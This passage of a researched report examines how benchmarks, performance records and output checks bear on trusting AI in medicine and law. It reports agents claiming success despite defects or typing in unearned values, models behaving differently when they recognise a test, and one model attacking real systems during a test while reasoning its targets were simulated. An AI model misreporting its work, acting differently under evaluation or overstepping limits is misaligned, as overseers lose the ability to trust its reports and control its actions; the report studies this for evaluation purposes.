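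LexisNexis's slogan could still be true in the narrow sense that the company's links led to real documents. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed, it cited a real Virginia case that another judge had decided. Westlaw's tool generated a statement that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which no state court can do on federal law.

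The researchers chose many questions to probe weaknesses, so the tools' error rate in a lawyer's everyday work could be lower. But hallucinations were also common on general questions, including some from bar exam preparation. The figures are out of date, because LexisNexis had released a second version of its tool before the paper came out. The lesson about reputation is less dated. Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to its Westlaw tool and agreed only after the researchers had released their first results.

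### Newer legal tests

For *VLAIR* (2025), Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, put 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT, three specialist legal products and a group of lawyers. LawNext (2025) reports that the four AI products scored within four points of each other and all beat the lawyers, who did their research by hand. Alexi, one of the specialist products, was 80% accurate and the lawyers were 71% accurate, according to a press release for Alexi on Business Wire.

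On questions like these, then, a lawyer can no longer refuse to use AI on the ground that people are more accurate. Yet an accuracy of 80% still leaves many answers with something wrong in them, and a lawyer would have to find those errors before filing anything. (The 2024 and 2025 tests used different questions and scoring, so the rise from 65% to 80% is not a measure of progress.)

The test is less useful for choosing a product. If each answer was marked simply right or wrong, a score of 80% on 200 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 85%, so a four-point gap could easily be due to chance. The press release uses the result to build Alexi's reputation by stressing its nine-point lead over the lawyers, although a general chatbot did almost as well.

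*Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* also points out that the market leaders do not appear in the report. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. If ten equally good products take a test and only the makers of the four luckiest publish their scores, the published average will be too high.

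### From a score to a ward or courtroom

A benchmark score is the share of the available marks that a system earns under the conditions of the test. For a high score to justify relying on the system at work, four more things have to be true:

- The questions represent the task.
- The agreed answers are right, and the grader applies them correctly.
- The system did not meet the questions in its training data.
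- The people who use the system can get the same performance out of it.

Medical benchmarks often don't reflect real clinical work. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that questions in MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing questions, often lack context that a clinician would need. They built another benchmark, MR-Bench, from hospital data and report a pronounced gap between models' exam scores and their accuracy on real clinical decisions, even for advanced models. This makes sense because an exam question usually supplies the important findings and a short list of answers, whereas a doctor on a ward has to decide which findings to look for.

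Open-ended benchmark questions are more realistic but harder to grade. Ren and colleagues warn that scores can depend on who or what does the grading. Magesh and colleagues had an additional rater grade 48 answers without seeing the original grades, and the two sets of grades agreed 85.4% of the time. That is good for legal work, but competent raters still disagreed on about one answer in seven.

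Leaked questions can inflate a score considerably. Suppose a model can answer 60% of unfamiliar questions, but a quarter of the test was in its training data and it gets all of those right:

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 60% = 70%

Testers can avoid using questions a model was trained on by writing new ones, as Magesh and colleagues did for most of their set. But once testers publish the questions, developers may train the next model on them, perhaps without noticing.

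### When the public used the models

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested the last condition directly in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. The Oxford-led team asked 1,298 UK adults to respond to written medical scenarios as if they had come up at home. Participants had to name the medical conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written ten scenarios and agreed unanimously on the best course of action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant medical conditions.

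The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in a control group, whatever they would normally use. Most of the control group searched the internet or drew on what they already knew. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
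| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using a model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming relevant medical conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

The transcripts show that performance dropped both when users described the scenario in their own words and when they chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of these conversations. In a sample of 30, 16 began with a message that left out important information, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were right, so users were only slightly better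 than chance at telling the good suggestions from the bad ones.

Some of the fault lay with the models. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

An ordinary benchmark would have predicted little of this. Bean and colleagues picked 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions and found that the models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how well their users did. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while its users scored below 20%. When language models played the patients instead, they did better than the real participants, and their results correlated only weakly with the real ones.

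The models, working alone, also did well on scenarios that doctors had written for the experiment, so leaked exam questions cannot explain the gap. The participants were not ill, though, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully or less clearly. The three models are also old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The percentages shouldn't be applied to current chatbots, but a developer that claims to have solved this problem needs an experiment with people to prove it.

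### An audit of recorded passes

More recent benchmarks test agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer. In October 2026, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, examined whether such scores deserve belief. They took five agents and 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work that programs grade against experts' answers. The benchmark had recorded 84 passes on these tasks. Only 19 of them, or 22.6%, cleared all four of the audit's checks:

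- **Regrading.** The auditors ran the benchmark's own grading program again on the saved output. A pass failed this check if the program did not confirm it or could not run offline. This happened to 34 of the 84.
- **Source of the answer.** The auditors traced the values in each answer through the record of the run. If a program that the agent ran had calculated a value, the value counted as earned. If the agent had simply typed in a plausible number or copied one when the task required a calculation, it did not. Including runs on which the auditors reached no verdict, 31 passes failed.
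- **Honest reporting.** The auditors compared the agent's final message with the regraded result and the saved files. Seven passes failed because the agent had claimed success despite a concrete defect.
- **Repetition.** Each agent did each task five times. If the results did not all fall in the same band (pass, partial or fail), the recorded pass failed. There were 20 of these.

The numbers add up to more than 65 because some passes failed several checks. Regrading and repetition alone rejected 50 of the 84 passes, which limits the concern that the audit is circular because a language model helped to judge the source of the answer and the honesty of the report.

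A pass that failed only on repetition may still have been good work the first time, so 22.6% is not the share of passes with correct answers. The checks matter for predicting the next output, because an agent that succeeds one time in five can look the same in a single trial as one that always succeeds.

The figure is also somewhat uncertain. Leaving out tasks the auditors could not regrade raises it to 25.7%. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 passes (42.2%) cleared the checks, and unstable results were the main cause of failure. Neither figure is an error rate for medical or legal tools. But a hospital shown a high score for an agent should at least ask how many times the tester ran each task.

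### When a model recognises a test

Using test scores to predict how a system will behave in real use requires assuming that it behaves the same way in both settings. Language models can increasingly pick up signs that they are being tested, and if they act differently as a result, their scores measure only how they behave in tests.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported a test of a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure comes from 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and covers only one model in one pre-release test. Considering the possibility does not mean that the model concluded it was being tested or changed its behaviour.

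Anthropic's audit comes closer to measuring an effect. In 43% of transcripts, internal signals in Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no indication of which way the choices changed, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the model's awareness of being tested.

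It is not obvious how telling a model that it is being tested will change its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave another Anthropic model a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The paper calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task environment.

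*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, by OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), found a gap in the other direction. All six models it studied did worse in safety tests than in similar situations from real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. A wrong description shifted its results in the opposite direction from a correct one. A model may therefore fail a test because it misinterprets the test's purpose.

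In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. In July 2026 Mythos 5, an earlier model, tried to attack real people's systems during an AISI test. In simulated replications, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation.

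In medicine and law, the possibility that a model behaves differently when tested probably affects tests of conduct more than tests of knowledge. A model that doesn't know about a drug interaction can't report it just because it is being tested. But it might cite sources more carefully, or admit uncertainty more often, than it would for a doctor in ordinary use. Image classifiers like RAPID ICH are much less affected, since they receive the same kind of scan in a test as in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring in deployment and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, which is sensible if no single test can show how a model will behave in use.

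### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are still the best tool for some purposes. A multiple-choice test costs little, and a hospital can run the same questions on ten systems, or on one system before and after an update. Bean and colleagues, by contrast, needed more than a thousand people to compare three models. Open-ended legal questions cost more because lawyers have to grade the answers by hand. A benchmark can also prove a reputation wrong, as happened with the "hallucination-free" research tools.

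Low scores are usually more informative than high ones. Working alone, the three models in the Oxford experiment chose the best course of action in 48.8% to 64.7% of cases. Even before any participants were recruited, those scores were reason enough not to let the models decide, unsupervised, whether patients should go to hospital or stay at home. A flawed test can occasionally produce a low score, and in the October 2026 audit, regrading changed one or two recorded failures per agent to passes. But a tester can regrade a failed task much more easily than a hospital can find out that a system is weak by using it.

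A hospital could therefore use benchmarks to draw up a shortlist and then try those chatbots with its own staff and patients, much as the FDA's proposal puts clinical confirmation after benchmarking. It should give little weight to small differences in the shortlisted chatbots' scores. Of the models in the Oxford experiment, Command R+ named a relevant condition least often when working alone and most often when talking to people, although that lead may have been due to chance.

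## What does past performance show, and why is it hard to audit?

When a hospital tries a shortlisted system with its own staff and patients, it starts to build a record of past performance, meaning results on real cases. Such a record avoids some weaknesses of benchmarks, including leaked questions. But records range from tests on old scans to an experiment with 100,000 women, and these support very different conclusions.

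| Evidence | How researchers get it | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective accuracy | Run the system on stored cases with known answers | How often it would have been right on those cases | Whether other cases are similar |
| Validation at a new site | Do the same with cases from a place that played no part in building it | Whether the error rates carry over | Whether it works with live data |
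| Silent running | Run it on live cases but hide the outputs from staff | Whether it works with today's patients and equipment | How staff will respond to it |
| Randomised trial | Let chance decide who works with the system | Whether people do better because of it | Rare harms and later versions |
| Monitoring in use | Track outputs and outcomes after the system goes live | Whether something has changed | What would have happened without it |

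Each type of evidence up to randomised trials is better than the one before it at showing whether a system helps anyone. Monitoring is worse than a trial at showing benefit, because it usually has no comparison group, but it is the only evidence about the current version of the system and the current patients.

Validation at a new site usually relies on old data too. *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, an editorial from October 2026, points out that such a study can't show whether the data a model needs will be available when a doctor needs the prediction, or whether doctors will take notice of it. Running the model silently, with its predictions hidden from doctors, can show whether the data are available in time, but not how doctors will respond.

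### The evidence behind 1,357 devices

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to registered prospective trials, though by their own count four of those trials were actually retrospective. Twelve had posted results. Only three had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Most of the others measured accuracy or another stand-in for such outcomes, and companies sponsored 32 of the 34.

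These figures probably understate the evidence. The reviewers found the trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, so they would have missed any later university trial that the FDA never linked. Some devices also don't need a trial of patient outcomes. If a program only outlines organs on a scan, it is enough to check that the outlines are correct. The lack of outcome trials is more worrying for a device that influences who gets treated.

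Other public evidence is also thin. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the FDA's summaries for 691 devices. Fewer than half gave a sample size, and the median was 300. Only 4.5% described the demographic make-up of the study's participants. Of the 305 that stated how the maker collected its data, 252 described purely retrospective collection. A hospital that buys such a device often can't tell whether the test patients resembled its own.

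### Two large trials

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the strongest evidence that AI helps doctors comes from breast screening and colonoscopy. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading mammograms. In the standard method, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI program scored each mammogram, used the score to send it to one radiologist or two, and helped them find suspicious areas.

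*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a trial in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Finding more cancers does not necessarily benefit patients, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, meaning those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one.

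*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The study was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more and narrowly did so, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, while sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without.

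This is a very good record by the standards of medical AI. It covers the program and the radiologists working together, as Schmidt and Blatt think an assessment should. Deaths from breast cancer would be a still better outcome to measure, but they take much longer to count. Even MASAI might not have qualified as patient-centred under the strict definition in the review of 1,357 devices.

The evidence for language models is weaker. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, built one into its medical records software to comment on clinicians' decisions. An early study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), estimated that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda. All the surveyed clinicians who used it said it improved their care, and 75% called the effect "substantial".

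In 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reported a randomised trial of the tool. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore didn't establish a benefit, and the researchers think any benefit is probably modest. They found no sign that the tool was unsafe.

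Yet experts who reviewed notes from 2,000 visits were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate if the clinician had used the tool. Care may have improved, but with too few treatment failures for the trial to detect it, or the tool may mainly have improved what clinicians wrote down. Clinicians also fully followed the tool's advice in only 195 of 1,000 reviewed cases with its most serious alert, which would limit any effect. Whatever the explanation, expert ratings of notes and clinicians' enthusiasm cannot replace measuring patient outcomes.

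### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a major American supplier of medical records software, released a model in 2018 that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so guessing gets 0.5.

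University of Michigan researchers then tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and measured an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. About 12% of those alerts were correct.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by picking up signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh thought Epic's definition mattered less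 to patients, but he did not think its analysis contained a mistake.

In outside tests, the first model's AUC ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems while the old version ran silently. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and was higher at every site.

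So the 2021 figures no longer describe the current product, though more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025. The new version's AUC also doesn't show how much the alert threshold needs to vary between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of the patients with an alert developed sepsis. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore get far too many alerts or miss many more cases.

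A vendor could also truthfully advertise very different accuracy figures for the same system, depending on how it counts alerts. At the University of Michigan, 13% of patients with an alert developed sepsis at some point during their stay. But when researchers treated each 15-minute score as a separate prediction about the next four hours, only 2% of the high scores were right.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

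A system may have a spotless record simply because it hasn't handled many cases. If it fails in a share *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean cases, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 clean cases. If one failure occurs, it takes about 47,000 cases in total.

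Only cases where the failure could have happened count towards *n*, so scans without a bleed can't be used to measure how often a tool misses bleeds. At the Danish base rate, a hospital that scans 200 patients a month sees about 15 bleeds. It would need 20 months to collect 300 of them and more than 160 years to collect 30,000. Someone would also have to establish the right answer for every scan.

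Each type of case must also be as common in the test as it will be in real use, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains. Correlated cases provide less evidence. Ten scans of the same patient show less than scans of ten patients, because a tool that reads the first correctly will probably read the others correctly too.

Hospitals can speed this up by pooling their records. Two hundred hospitals of that size, all using the same version, would see 30,000 bleeds in ten months. But the combined figure could hide a hospital where the tool often fails.

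Another approach comes from research on self-driving cars, whose developers may be unable to show in advance that the failure rate is low enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes staged deployment, in which safe operation on a small scale provides the evidence for the next, larger stage. A hospital could similarly start by letting a tool reorder the queue, and give it more influence only after enough cases without a failure. This limits the harm a bad tool can do, but it works only if the tool doesn't change between stages.

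### What an update does to the record

Strictly, the 3/*n* rule applies to one version of a system, so each update resets *n* to zero. Suppose a tool reads 200 scans a month and its vendor updates it once a year. Each version reads only 2,400 scans, and even if it never fails, that is only enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 800.

Most updates change only part of how a system behaves, so ignoring the old record altogether would be too strict, but it is hard to know which part has changed. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007), which concerns engineered systems in general, notes that uncertainty about the effect of a change often outweighs the information in the old record.

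*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara, the program used in MASAI, on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. Radiologists had found cancer in 737 of them. Version 1.7 gave 642 of those the top risk score, and version 2.1 gave it to 689. The newer version raised 58 cancers to the top score but lowered 11 that had previously received it. In a programme where only top-scoring mammograms get a second reader, the update would have left those 11 women without one.

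The number of interval cancers given the top score barely changed, from 90 with the old version to 89 with the new one, even though 23 cancers gained the top score and 24 lost it. The new version also gave the top score to more of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily (963 instead of 774).

MASAI tested version 1.7, but version 2.1 had been available for more than a year when the trial's final results appeared in January 2026. The trial and the comparison both give a hospital buying the newer version some reason to trust it, but no trial of that size has shown that radiologists do as well with it.

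Running the old and new versions on the same stored cases is probably the best remedy. It is cheap, and experts can concentrate on the cases where the versions differ. In Norway, the versions differed on 69 of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found. This comparison can't show how staff will respond to the new version.

The method also requires someone to know that an update has happened. A vendor can change how a language model behaves without changing the model itself. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists the instructions given to the model, the documents it can search, its filters and the routing of requests as parts of the system under test. It recommends that every reliability claim specify the version it covers and the changes that would require a new assessment. This is sensible, but a hospital can't apply it to changes the vendor doesn't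 disclose.

### Drift

A record can also go out of date while the software stays the same. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google program on mammograms of 115,973 women screened in the UK in 2015 and 2016. It identified 54% of the cancers found within 39 months, compared with 44% for the first human reader, and would have recalled 6.5% of women for further tests.

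In 2023 the researchers ran the program silently at two London screening services, with a threshold based on the old data. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers adjusted the threshold, which lowered the program's rates to 6.7% and 10%. Newer scanners are one possible cause of the high initial rates. In the old data, the program recalled 10.9% of women scanned on one manufacturer's newer model and 6.3% of those scanned on its older one.

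The program's AUC for cancers found at screening was 0.98 in both periods, so it was still good at ranking women by risk. But the cut-off no longer suited its scores, and a hospital that monitored only the AUC would not have detected the problem.

Silent running revealed this before it affected any patient. After a system goes live, staff can monitor figures that are available quickly, such as the recall rate, and adjust the threshold when those figures change. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests similar substitutes for outcomes that take longer to measure, such as 5-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival.

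But a stand-in measure can change without any fault in the AI, for example because a different group of women came for screening that week. Kelly and colleagues saw large swings from week to week. Raising a threshold to reduce recalls also means missing some cancers. The silent phase included only 73 women with cancers found at screening, and missed cancers may take years to appear.

### People whose outcomes nobody sees

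Some outcomes are never observed. A judge who jails a defendant because of a high risk score will not find out whether the defendant would have reoffended if released.

Suppose a tool rates 100 defendants as high risk. Judges jail 70 and release 30, of whom 6 reoffend. The recorded reoffending rate is 20%, but judges probably released the people who seemed safest. If all 100 had been released, the rate could have been anywhere from 6%, if none of the 70 jailed defendants had reoffended, to 76%, if all of them had. More cases of the same kind would not narrow that range.

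Where courts assign cases to judges at random, researchers can compare strict judges with lenient ones. The lenient judges release some people whom the strict ones would have jailed, so researchers can see how those people behave after release. But this provides no information about defendants whom even the most lenient judge would jail.

Medical records have similar gaps. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so a patient with unrecognised sepsis counted as not having it. If the model had also missed that patient, its error would have counted as a correct prediction.

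In medicine, at least, a good remedy is to establish the correct diagnosis for every patient or for a random sample. In Denmark, neuroradiologists read every scan, including those that RAPID ICH hadn't flagged. MASAI followed women for up to two years after screening to find the cancers that screening had missed. But the definitive test can be expensive, and it is hard to justify when it is risky, such as a biopsy for someone who appears healthy.

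### Outputs that change the outcome

A doctor who receives a warning may prevent the event it predicted, which makes a correct warning look wrong. Suppose a tool raises alerts for 100 patients, of whom 50 would deteriorate without treatment, and misses another 20 who will deteriorate. Half its alerts are right, and its sensitivity is 50 out of 70, or 71%. Doctors then treat the patients with alerts and prevent 30 of the 50 deteriorations. Only 20 of the 100 alerts now look right, and the apparent sensitivity is 20 out of 40, or 50%. A hospital might drop the tool because of these lower figures, even though they fell because its alerts helped doctors prevent harm.

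Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction. The hospital estimates how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented and adds them back:

true share of alerts that are right = (bad outcomes after an alert + bad outcomes prevented) ÷ number of alerts

In the example this is (20 + 30) ÷ 100, or 50%, which is the correct figure. The correction worked well in simulations, but in a real hospital it depends on a good estimate of how much the treatment helps, and on the untestable assumption that no unmeasured factor influenced both which patients got treated and how they fared.

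Hospitals could avoid that assumption by hiding the alerts for a random group of patients. This is an ordinary trial before anyone knows whether the tool works, but it is harder to defend once doctors depend on the alerts, because the patients without them may get worse care.

The opposite error is more dangerous. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to every patient with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows, and stops treating patients with a poor prognosis. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most. Those patients die sooner, as the model predicted, so its AUC goes up.

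They also prove, in a simplified setting, that a model whose predicted risks match the observed frequencies both before and after doctors start using it has not changed anyone's outcome. Stable accuracy may therefore mean that a tool meant to change treatment is not helping patients. The best protection is a trial that compares patients' outcomes with and without the tool, as in Kenya. Such trials are slow and expensive, and the tool may have changed by the time they finish.

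Similarly, an innocent person could plead guilty after a face match to avoid a longer sentence, and the match would then count as a success in police records.

### Errors that never reach the record

Monitoring often depends on someone reporting errors. Reports about US medical devices go into an FDA database called MAUDE, which *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* draws on. To file a useful report, a doctor has to notice that something went wrong, suspect the software and take the time to write it up. If a tool fails to flag a bleed and the radiologist overlooks it too, the hospital may record only a human error.

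Few error reports can mean few errors or few people looking for them. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis that linked 6% of 950 AI devices to recalls, nearly half of which came in the first year after clearance. The early recalls are a reason to watch new devices closely, but the lack of a recall doesn't show that the other 94% work well.

Policing has no clear equivalent of a recall. The ACLU of Florida's count of 15 wrongful arrests includes only the cases that became public. If a detective questions the wrong person and then drops the matter, there may be no record of the software's mistake.

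Hospitals can look for errors instead of waiting for reports by having experts re-read a random sample of cases without seeing the tool's output. The sample must include cases the tool didn't flag, because those contain the misses. It also has to be fairly large. In Denmark, 8 of the 586 unflagged scans showed a bleed. At that rate, a reviewer who re-read 100 unflagged scans would find no misses about a quarter of the time.

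### Small groups

A tool can perform excellently across a whole population even when there is little evidence of how it performs for a small group. Kelly and colleagues found no systematic differences between demographic groups, but they could not rule out a meaningful drop in sensitivity for women of mixed ethnicity. Among the 1,132 women in that group, the program's sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points lower than the first reader's. At the study's overall cancer rate, about 20 of these women would have had cancer, so one missed cancer could account for the whole difference.

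That study began with 125,000 women. Most device trials are far smaller. Abulibdeh and colleagues found that only 9 of the 34 trials they reviewed reported results for any subgroup. Three reported results by race or ethnicity, and none by language.

Researchers can collect extra cases from small groups or combine data from many hospitals. But when they combine data, a difference between hospitals can look like a difference between groups of patients. A study of any size also still has the reference class problem.

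### Who can examine the system?

An auditor needs to know what the system predicted, which version made each prediction, and what actually happened, for successes as well as failures. Different organizations often hold different parts of this information. Epic owns its sepsis model, but hospitals hold the patient records. Michigan's researchers could test the model in 2021 because their hospital was already using it. A hospital deciding whether to buy the model would have had to rely on Epic's figures or someone else's study.

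Wong and colleagues could cite only a Microsoft Teams meeting in February 2025 as the source for Epic's own tests of the second version. The AUCs reported there, 0.83 to 0.86, were broadly in line with what they found. Still, an outsider can't check whether those figures used an unusual definition of sepsis, which was the problem with the first version.

Companies often keep their code and training data secret. Auditors usually learn more from running the system on chosen cases than from reading its code, as with DNA-mixture software. Hospitals could insist on contracts that allow such tests and require logs of the version, settings and original output. Without the training data, they would still find it hard to detect some problems, such as test cases that had already been used in training.

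This remedy works less well in criminal justice. A police force can negotiate access before it buys a face recognition system, but the people it later arrests, who have the strongest interest in finding errors, have no part in that contract. A defence expert with access to the software would still need the police files on earlier searches to find out how often matches had led to the wrong person, including files on searches in which officers investigated a candidate and then dropped the matter.

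## What can be checked about an output before it is used?

Someone who cannot examine a system's record may still be able to test its output. For some problems, certifying algorithms allow an especially strong test. A certifying algorithm returns each answer with a witness, which is extra information that proves the answer correct. A checker, usually a much simpler program, then tests the witness, so the user has to trust only the checker.

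McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, use the greatest common divisor as an example. Suppose a program reports that 18 is the largest whole number that divides both 252 and 198. It is easy to confirm that 18 divides both, but a larger number might do so too. The program therefore also returns 4 and −5 as a witness, because

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which equals 18, so it can't be larger than 18. A faulty program might have answered 9, which also divides both numbers, but it could not have supplied a valid witness for 9, because adding or subtracting multiples of 252 and 198 always gives a multiple of 18. The user doesn't need to know how the program found 4 and −5, or that such a pair always exists.

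Mehlhorn and Näher adopted this approach after finding a bug in LEDA, their software library. The bug was in a program that tested whether a network can be drawn without any lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a network for which the program had answered no, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. The algorithm was correct, but the programmer had implemented it incorrectly. McConnell and colleagues think users had accepted the program's answers partly because they knew the algorithm was correct. Their knowledge of the algorithm was a record-based ground for relying on the program, and a single drawing showed that this ground had failed. The corrected program gives either a layout without crossings or a part of the network that makes one impossible.

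*Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) points out that with a certifying algorithm, an error goes unnoticed only if the program gives a wrong answer and the checker fails to reject the witness. Checkers can have bugs too. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes how to prove mathematically that a checker accepts only valid witnesses, which is more practical than proving the whole program correct.

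Outputs in medicine and law rarely come with proof this conclusive. A proof about 252 and 198 needs only those two numbers, but a proof that a patient has sepsis would need facts about her body that may not be in her records. A doctor or lawyer can usually test only part of an output, and passing that test rules out only some errors.

### From weaker checks to stronger ones

| Check | What a pass rules out | What can still be wrong |
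|---|---|---|
| The input is within the tool's intended scope | Use on a type of patient or image the tool was not meant for | The answer |
| The stated model and version really ran | Confusion with another version's record | The answer |
| A cited source exists, contains the quoted words and supports the claim | Invented or misdescribed sources | The source, or the choice of sources |
| A calculation or rule holds | Slips in arithmetic and breaches of the rule | The inputs, or the rule |
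| An independent method agrees | Errors that only one of the methods makes | Anything both methods get wrong |

This order is only approximate. Agreement between two nearly identical programs, for example, may be worth less than a check of the arithmetic.

Checks of scope and version show whether the system's record applies to an answer, though they don't test the answer itself. A hospital still running version 1.0 of RAPID ICH would be wrong to rely on the figures for version 3.0. If the software runs on the hospital's own computers, staff can compare its digital fingerprint (a short code calculated from the program file) with that of the version researchers tested. If it runs on the vendor's servers, staff may have to trust the vendor about which version is in use. Scope is easier to check when the limits are simple. A program can read a patient's age from the scan file and reject a child's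 scan, but detecting an illness that is unusual in a way nobody anticipated would be harder.

### A dose for an 80-year-old woman

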